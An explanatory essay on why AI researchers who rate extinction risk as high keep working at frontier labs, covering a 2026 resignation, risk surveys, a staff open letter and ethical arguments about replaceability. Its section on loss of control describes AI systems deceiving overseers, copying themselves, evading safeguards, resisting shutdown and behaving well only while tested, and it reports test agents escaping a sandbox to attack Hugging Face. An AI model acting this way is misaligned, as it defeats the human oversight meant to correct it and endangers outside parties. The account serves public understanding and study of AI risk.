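# Why AI Researchers Who Rate Extinction Risk as High Still Work on Frontier AI

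## The question, and the exchange that made it public in September 2026

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of their researchers and executives say publicly that the systems they are working towards could kill everyone, yet they continue the work. Outsiders tend to find this incoherent or suspicious. For years, people in the field have offered reasons for continuing, but the question reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when one researcher resigned over the danger and two of his colleagues agreed with him about it but stayed.

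Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, was a 27-year-old Briton who had spent three years on pretraining research (work on the first and largest stage of training a model), first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his departure in a thread on X on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) and "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the whole thread.

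Press accounts give different dates for Coxon's posts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says Coxon posted on a Monday, while TechSpot (2026) shows the posts dated 9 September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* says late Tuesday, which is almost certainly right, because a post made late on Tuesday 8 September in America would be dated 9 September in Europe.

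### Why Coxon left

Coxon expects AI systems that can break into any computer, transform a scientific field overnight and acquire real power. He wrote that the people building them believe these systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they admit to more fear in private than to the press. The companies are nonetheless heading for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Coxon argues that entering that phase while rushing to work out safety would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He thinks there may be a better path, in which American companies agree to slow down together. He believes recent accidents have made such an agreement easier, though preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

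He criticized each employer for a different reason. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese (Booth, 2026), he added that OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money or had not thought about the stakes, though its leaks also made frank discussion difficult and executives' real views hard to read. He thinks Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but have reached a bad conclusion, and are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly.

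He had acted on something like Anthropic's reasoning himself. He told the Wall Street Journal that he moved there because of its reputation for safety, and that he found its safety efforts earnest. But he came to doubt whether any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later, and that a sometimes excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped to justify continuing. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, and better evidence of how the race looked to someone who had taken part in it.

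No single discovery prompted the decision. Coxon told Booth that things were clearly speeding up and were not under control. As an example of the speed, he cited OpenAI's recent announcement that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. He said he "definitely" regretted his part in the work, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

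Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic with no equity because he had been there four months and none vests before six. He left shortly before a stock market listing that could value the company at up to $2 trillion. (TechSpot reports that he joined only in July, which does not fit his account.) He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation, which is relevant to the common charge that such warnings are marketing. He still holds equity in OpenAI.

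### Two colleagues who agreed and stayed

Fortune (2026) noted that people in more senior positions had said much the same at least four times since 2023. This time, the post drew more than 100 million views, and current employees of the company endorsed the post's central claim under their own names.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes the rest of his reply, in which he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up, Hubinger said he thought the risk from present models was low.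 He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was coming faster than Anthropic had thought.

The second reply came from Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies continue partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He added that many staff desperately want to slow down, and that he had signed an open letter to that effect in July. Marks gave no figures for his remark about seniority, which is one insider's impression from the company where,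 by Coxon's account, people discuss the danger most openly.

Neither reply addressed Coxon's charge that the companies are irresponsible or defended the kind of work he had been doing. Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and Marks said he is at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. Researchers who make the models more powerful need a different reason, and the exchange gives one only secondhand, from Coxon, who discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left. He told Booth that they broadly agreed about the risk but stayed because of a kind of fatalism. They believed that the race is happening anyway, so the best they can do is concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible.

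### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, engineers have it predict what comes next in a vast body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next ones. This stage takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and it produces a system with wide knowledge but no consistent way of using it.

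Further training shapes how the system behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Other teams test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the company adds filters and monitoring before release.

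Nobody writes out the model's behaviour as instructions, the way a programmer writes ordinary software. Marks made this central to his post. He wrote that developers have methods that push a model towards better behaviour, but none that can robustly align it. Insofar as there is a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

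Capability work is the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, and Coxon's pretraining research is a clear example. Safety work, which Hubinger and Marks do, aims to make the systems act as people intend and stay under human control. The two overlap, since teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Safety researchers who want to study the most capable models also need somebody to build them.

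### How an AI system might escape human control

The usual argument starts from the fact that training rewards a system's behaviour without access to its motives, so the system may end up with aims slightly different from those its developers intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, has more money and computing power, and prevents others from changing its aims. A capable enough system would therefore have reason to seek those things whatever it ultimately wanted, even if it didn't hate people. If it also knew when people were testing it, it would have reason to behave well until good behaviour no longer served its aims.

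Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists what researchers fear such a system would do: deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist shutdown. Recursive self-improvement would make this behavior harder to catch, because the systems would change faster than anyone could study them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. He wrote that most people could then die, a weaker claim than saying everyone would.

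The blogger Sean Goedecke is unconvinced by the obvious objection that someone would turn the AI off. He argues that an AI able to build a super-plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to a data centre where nobody would shut it down. This argument applies only to very capable systems, so people who doubt that such systems are coming have no reason to accept it.

Parts of the story have already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that their developers did not detect it. Anthropic and Meta also had breakouts. Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of being tested is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. These episodes show that current systems will get around containment when it blocks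 a task, but none involved a system that people could not stop.

### What a personal probability of extinction means

Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, as an insurer does with house fires. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that such numbers are not measurements and that this one was Hubinger's own, not a company forecast. Someone who holds it thinks extinction is at least as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will not show Hubinger was wrong, because he thinks survival is 90% likely, or a little less.

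Researchers call such a figure "p(doom)", but they use the term for different outcomes and periods. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given 10% to 20% for human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everybody dies. Coxon spoke of what could happen by about 2030 but gave no number, and Hubinger's number covers the period to 2036, so no one in this exchange put extinction by 2030 at 10%.

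Two people can also reach the same figure from very different beliefs. If nearly all the danger lies in superintelligence, as Hubinger's remark about present models suggests, then roughly:

P(extinction within ten years) = P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(extinction in that time, if superintelligence arrives)

Two researchers can both put the risk of extinction at about 10% for different reasons. One might see a 50% chance that superintelligence comes soon and a 20% chance that it would then cause extinction, while the other puts those chances at 15% and 67%. The first thinks superintelligence may well come soon and humanity would probably survive it, so working to improve the odds looks like a sensible career. The second thinks it probably won't come soon but would usually be fatal, and so has more reason to want nobody to build it.

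Many serious researchers give far lower figures, and some put the risk near zero because they do not expect the leap in AI ability that the argument depends on. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board an aircraft with those odds.

Researchers also can't tell whether they should quit from their risk estimate alone, because that depends on their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. With about eight billion people alive, work that lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, and work that raised it by as much would lose the same number. Most of the dispute over staying or leaving is about whether a researcher's work raises or lowers the risk, and by how much.

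### An early list of reasons

Worried researchers had been answering the question well before Coxon's thread. In June 2023, shortly after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Daniel Eth (2023), in *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don’t AI Researchers Quit?*, sorted the answers for lay readers. He meant neither to defend the researchers nor to criticise them. He thought that the apparent contradiction was pushing outsiders towards near-conspiratorial explanations. His seven reasons use the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, for AI that can match or outdo people across a wide range of tasks:

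1. Their own research is not risky.
2. AGI is inevitable, and more likely to go well if they are involved.
3. AGI is far enough away that they can keep working for now.
4. They are committed to science for its own sake.
5. The benefits of AGI outweigh even the risk of extinction.
6. Advancing AI lowers catastrophic risk on balance, because it reduces other dangers.
7. AGI is worth having even if it does cause human extinction.

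Most people called AI researchers can say that their own research is harmless. Eth compared them to "energy researchers", a label that would cover both solar panel designers and engineers extracting oil. A solar panel designer can warn about oil extraction without hypocrisy, but this defense doesn't work for someone training the next frontier model. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to Eth that a significant minority of AI researchers welcome extinction. Asked for a source, he cited Eth's own examples and accounts he had come across on Twitter. That is thin support, and nobody in the September exchange said they welcomed extinction.

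The other five reasons are examined below. Inevitability has grown into three separate arguments: that someone else would do the work anyway, that a careful company at the frontier is better than a careless one, and that democracies must get there before China. The two appeals to AI's benefits are discussed together, and the belief that there is still time has become a debate about when to stop. Love of science shares a section with pay. Eth left pay out, while Marks, who was writing about companies and not individuals, came close to naming it first.

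## What surveys and staff letters show about researchers' beliefs

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company, and the views of three people don't show how many of their colleagues agree. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers about the risk, but none of the surveys covered here specifically sampled staff at frontier companies. More than a thousand of these staff signed a public letter in July 2026, but it contains no risk estimates.

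### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research. They offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people, 15% of those with working addresses, answered in October 2023.

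In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in January 2024 turned this into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment, though someone who expected people to survive under the permanent control of machines could also have given a high number.

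Each respondent saw one of three versions of this question, chosen at random. Everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, gives the share of respondents who answered 10% or above for each wording.

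| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI, the cause specified in the second row, is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second row's event can't be more likely than the first's. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, and the 2022 round had the same gap. Mentioning a loss of control probably brought a concrete story to mind. Most respondents don't seem to have a settled estimate that they would give however the question was worded.

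Other people's answers vary much more with the format of the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two formats, one of which gave the odds of other unlikely events as examples. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million between the two. AI researchers are more used to numbers and show no sign of being this suggestible, but the difference between an answer of 5% and one of 10% is still not reliable.

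Under every wording of the question, a large share of respondents, from 38% to just over half, gave at least 10%. This shows that working in AI while seeing a substantial chance of disaster was already common well before the events of 2026. Hubinger's estimate was also above 10%, but it covered a single decade, whereas the survey questions covered a century or had no time limit. The survey therefore doesn't show that two in five AI researchers are as worried as Hubinger.

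About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Seniority made little difference to estimates across the field in 2023, though Marks could still be right that more senior staff at AI developers are more concerned.

### Whether worried researchers wanted to slow down

Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% of all respondents chose "much slower" and 16% "much faster".

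For this question, respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the usual reason for not slowing down, which is the fear of less careful rivals. Most still didn't want to go slower.

If 47% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, as in the table, and only 35% wanted slower progress, then at least about 12% held the high estimate without wanting even a universal slowdown. The other wordings give minimums from 3% to 16%, and the real number could be much larger. Competition can't be the whole reason these researchers carried on. They may have thought that the benefits were worth the risk, that there was still time, or that slowing down would not make AI safer. The survey had no question about their reasons, but 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had.

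### How old these figures are

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. Its 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the results as "coming soon". In March 2026, the creator of a Manifold betting question about the results, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was extending its deadline because they had still not come out. There is no sign they have appeared since, so the latest published round is now three years old.

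In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in less than three. People who had underestimated the pace of AI by that much might well give different answers about its dangers today, though not necessarily higher ones. The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

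### Who answers, and what they hear in the question

With a response rate of 15%, if 47% of those who replied gave at least 10%, then we know that about 7% of everyone invited holds that view. Because the other 85% didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere between 7% and 92%.

The extremes are implausible, because AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because extinction came up. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as the whole sample, which is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the headline figure. Self-selection can also bias results in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario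 Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes that these surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

A more serious gap concerns frontier companies. When Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people who had and hadn't replied, they found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average. Those who did respond had the same median as academics. But "industry" here means anyone at a company who had published at one of the six venues, which leaves out frontier staff who don't publish.

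In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In the summer of 2024, they wrote to 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% of respondents named existential risks, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater.

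This is compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Someone who names "misuse" may also have a catastrophe in mind. The open-ended question measures which concern is most prominent in people's minds, and the great majority named something else. So the 10% figures shouldn't be taken to mean that half the field works in fear of extinction.

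The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts puts the later survey's response rate at 4%, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The higher figure includes every questionnaire started, while the lower one includes only the 4,260 analyzed. By the lower figure's measure, the 2023 survey had a considerably higher response rate.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for probabilities. Their answers fell into two broad clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, including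 self-preservation.

The clusters are closer together than this suggests. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks were generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about ideas from safety research. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any aim gives an AI system reason to seek power. He concludes that explaining the concepts better should come first. That may be right, but worried people are also more likely to read about the concepts, and most of the safety researchers in his sample, at most ten or so, came from a single fellowship programme.

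### Why nobody should average the surveys

Self-selection has a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what a Harvard audience thought before one such event, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the median among AI researchers. The Harvard question differed slightly and came after more than two further years of AI progress, but the gap was surely due mainly to who chose to attend.

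Much the same applies to a February 2026 poll of attendees at an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not specify AI as the cause. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw disempowerment as most of the danger. People who devote their careers to a risk have usually concluded first that it is large, so the poll is evidence of how worried this community is but provides very little information about AI researchers in general.

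Grace and colleagues also cite lower estimates from a 2022 forecasting exercise. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the AI experts who took part gave 3%. Those figures exclude disempowerment, which must be part of why they are lower.

These surveys asked about different events over different periods and sampled different populations, so their results can't be combined into a single expert estimate. A pooled median would mostly reflect how many people each survey reached. Adding the 59 safety leaders to 1,321 published researchers, for example, would leave the median near 5% whatever the 59 believed.

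### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter that Marks mentioned in September, "Pacing the Frontier", comes closest to showing directly what frontier staff believe. It appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face. The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text, which is only a few sentences long, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities outrunning "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that society may need a way to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

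The signatories then ask only that the US government support an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development that AI itself carries out. Pacing means slowing development across companies and countries together. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't mention extinction.

On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the public list under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the time thezvi wrote about the letter the next day, the total was 1,224. He also quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed at three of the companies:

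| Company | Share who had signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they are approximate and include everyone from researchers to sales staff. The signatories also include a recruiter and an account executive. At least one of the Google signatories works in the cloud business rather than at DeepMind, so the 1.9% is a little too high. The shares could be much larger among researchers alone. If a third of the staff did technical work and nearly all the signatures came from them, about one in eight technical staff had signed by that evening.

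Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Staff at those two companies were therefore hardly defying their employers by signing, although 267 people on the saved list chose to remain anonymous. The high share at Anthropic fits Coxon's view that its staff take the danger more seriously than OpenAI's do, but the chief executive's signature may also have contributed.

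It is much harder to tell how worried the signatories are. thezvi, who supports the letter, points out that its wording lets people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks or believing that the time to act has come. He thinks this was deliberate and wise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the opening line, about a better future that "is not guaranteed", obscures a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and others who put it above 90%. Both groups could sign, and so could someone who thought extinction very unlikely but wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI development. In their published comments, some signatories raise the possibility of an indefinite ban on AI development, while others say they oppose stopping.

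One also cannot infer much from the 96% who had not signed. Some will have disagreed with the request. Others may have missed it on its first day, distrusted government involvement, worried about their jobs, or found it too weak. The 4% figure measures only how many were willing to support one sentence of policy, so it would be wrong to treat it as the share of staff who are afraid.

It is even weaker evidence of whether researchers think they should stay. Hubinger and Coxon are both on the saved list, but six weeks later only one of them had left.

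### The survey that is missing

None of the surveys covered here asked frontier staff both how large they think the risk is and why they stay. Vael Gates came closest by exploring researchers' reasoning at length in about 100 interviews around March 2022. According to Field, who drew his nine statements from 42 of the transcripts, Gates presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought of them. The interviews give a good picture of why researchers accept or reject the arguments, but they predate ChatGPT and don't cover why those who accept the arguments keep building frontier systems.

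A survey that did both would have to draw separate samples of capability and safety researchers from the companies' staff lists. An outside body would need to run it and guarantee anonymity, since researchers are unlikely to tell their employer that their work is probably making things worse. The survey should ask separately about extinction and disempowerment by a fixed date, and split each estimate into the chance that superintelligence arrives by then and the chance of disaster if it does. Randomly varying the wording of the questions would show how much the answers depend on it.

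The survey should then ask respondents to explain in their own words why they stay, before showing them any list of reasons, because a list makes it easy to pick the most respectable one. The most useful questions would be whether they think their own work raises or lowers the risk, and what would happen if they left. It would also help to ask what they would do if every company slowed down together, and what event would make them resign. Asking the same people again a year later would show whether they left if the event they named had happened.

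Such a survey would also need to include former employees. A sample of current staff leaves out anyone who resigned over the danger, so it would overstate how persuasive current and former staff as a whole found the reasons for staying.

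## "If I do not build it, someone else will"

The colleagues Coxon consulted before he resigned believed that the race would go on with or without them. That belief combines two claims. Inevitability is the claim that superintelligence is coming whoever works on it. Replaceability is the claim that if one person declines a job, someone else will do the same work. The two claims lead to different arguments, though people often conflate them.

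From inevitability:

1. Several well-funded groups are trying to build superintelligence, and at least one will succeed whether or not I take part.
2. Refusing to take part is worthwhile only if it helps to prevent that outcome.
3. So I have no reason to refuse.

From replaceability:

1. If I turn this job down, the company will hire someone who does it about as well.
2. The harm I do by taking the job is the difference between what happens if I take it and what would happen if I didn't.
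3. So taking the job does almost no harm.

Superintelligence could be inevitable without every researcher being replaceable, and the reverse is also possible. If governments agreed to shut down every frontier project, superintelligence would not be inevitable, even if companies could have filled every vacancy until then. Superintelligence might also be certain to arrive, but arrive a year sooner because of one exceptional researcher.

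Geoffrey Hinton has come close to making both the replaceability and the inevitability arguments. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. He applied replaceability to his whole career, consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". In an interview with Lazarus for the Spectator, he called this the "standard excuse" and said he didn't really have regrets, partly because the benefits had looked great until very recently. He also came close to the inevitability argument, saying there was no chance of a pause because China would not join one. He added that his former student Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was quite concerned but did not think that OpenAI stopping its research would solve the problem.

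Hinton had just left Google and was looking back on work he had done before he took the danger seriously, so his remark gives little support to someone who already sees the danger and is deciding whether to carry on. By calling the argument an excuse, he also seems to have admitted that it didn't fully justify that work.

Elon Musk gave inevitability as his reason for starting an AI company. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him saying in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he could be a spectator or a participant, and preferred to participate. But the inevitability of AI doesn't favour participating over watching or campaigning against it. Musk's entry also added another well-funded company to the field, which made it slightly more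 likely that AI would be built whether or not any other developer took part.

### George the chemist

Philosophers discussed this reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who would pursue the research more zealously.

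A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce, would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Bernard Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, and that utilitarianism cannot account for this because it holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George has built his life partly around certain convictions. If he must drop them whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more wellbeing, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity.

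George has a better case for taking the job than a capability researcher who relies on replaceability alone. He would slow the research down, whereas the capability researcher claims only that AI would advance about as fast either way. George is also desperate for work, unlike most people who can get a job at a frontier company. Anyone who agrees with Williams about George should therefore find the capability researcher's argument even weaker.

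Williams didn't think integrity should always decide the matter, though. In his companion case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to release nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right, though not obviously right, that Jim should accept. A researcher who sincerely believes that staying will prevent many deaths is closer to Jim than to George, but is no longer arguing that it makes no difference who does the work.

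### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover accepted that consequences should decide the matter and still found the excuse weak. His 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, opens with a weapons scientist who admits that his country would do better without such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could offer the same excuse, since somebody else would always take those jobs too. More recently, British politicians have defended arms sales to oppressive regimes by saying that the regimes would get weapons elsewhere. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls this the inconsequence argument.

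Glover's main answer was that the scientist has left out most of the consequences. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job instead probably wouldn't have done. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. Refusing on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science and lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. He may plan to take the job and work as slowly as he can get away with, but Glover doubted that people can keep such deceit from spreading to the rest of their lives.

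Williams had thought such effects too small to matter for George, who is not prominent enough for anyone to follow his example. Glover also conceded that they would not settle every case, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept the job. Few frontier researchers are in that position, since they usually have alternatives and their decisions can attract attention. Coxon was hardly a public figure before his resignation drew attention, though most resignations go unnoticed.

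Glover also criticised the idea of keeping one's hands clean. He argued that if refusing makes things worse, other people suffer so that the refuser can stay pure. His defence of refusal therefore depends on the effects of refusing, and someone who accepts it has to estimate them.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, helped popularise the idea of replaceability. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. Someone else would have performed many of them anyway, so the surgeon's real impact is fewer than a hundred lives saved. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes implied that the direct effect of taking a job is typically close to zero, and it used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

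It withdrew that advice and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Replaceability means that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and even half of a large harm is still large. The employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. The person who got the offer was the top candidate and may be much better than the next. And whoever takes the job gives up a job somewhere else.

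80,000 Hours also objected to the replaceability argument's second premise, which is that harm is only the difference a person makes. On most moral theories that don't look solely at consequences, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so anyway. Two years later, Todd and MacAskill (2017) concluded in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that pursuing a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the overall benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

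### A worked example

Nobody knows the real figures for frontier AI, so this example uses assumed ones. Suppose a capability researcher turns down a job, the company fills it with probability 0.9, and the replacement is 95% as good. On average, the company still gets 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the work the researcher would have done, so declining the job removes 0.145 of that work.

Now suppose that 5,000 such workers together add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 for each worker. Removing 0.145 of a worker avoids about 2,300 of them. In general:

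Expected deaths avoided by declining = (1 − p × q) × (R ÷ N) × 8 billion

Here p is the chance that the company fills the job, q is the replacement's output as a fraction of the original candidate's, R is the risk that all the workers together add, and N is the number of workers. Replaceability is a claim about p and q, while inevitability is a claim about R. If all 5,000 workers stopped and other people would still build the same thing just as soon and just as dangerously, R is zero and the researcher accounts for no expected deaths, even if nobody could replace them. But if R is one percentage point, the researcher has to be almost perfectly replaceable for the harm to disappear, since someone who is 99% replaceable still accounts for 160 expected deaths.

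The 2,300 deaths are an average over possible futures. In nearly all of them the decision changes nothing, and in about one in 3.4 million it determines whether everyone dies. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counted treating such small odds as zero among five common mistakes in moral mathematics. He argued that one might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million.

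Dividing the total risk by the number of workers can be a mistake, as Derek Parfit also showed. In one of his cases, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, that person's equal share of the credit is twenty lives, but the other four would have saved the miners anyway. If the fifth person could save ten people elsewhere, they should do that instead. The relevant figure is how much the total changes when one person is added or removed. The average across the 5,000 workers matches that figure only if risk rises in proportion to their number. If progress depends mostly on chips, for instance, one more researcher may add much less than the average.

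Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption changed | Workers removed by declining | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 2,300 |
| The company is certain to fill the job | 0.05 | 800 |
| The replacement is only 70% as good | 0.37 | 5,900 |
| The company fills the job only half the time | 0.525 | 8,400 |
| One more worker adds 30% of the average risk | 0.145 | 700 |
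| All 5,000 together add 0.1 percentage points | 0.145 | 230 |
| The company is certain to find someone 5% better | −0.05 | −800 |

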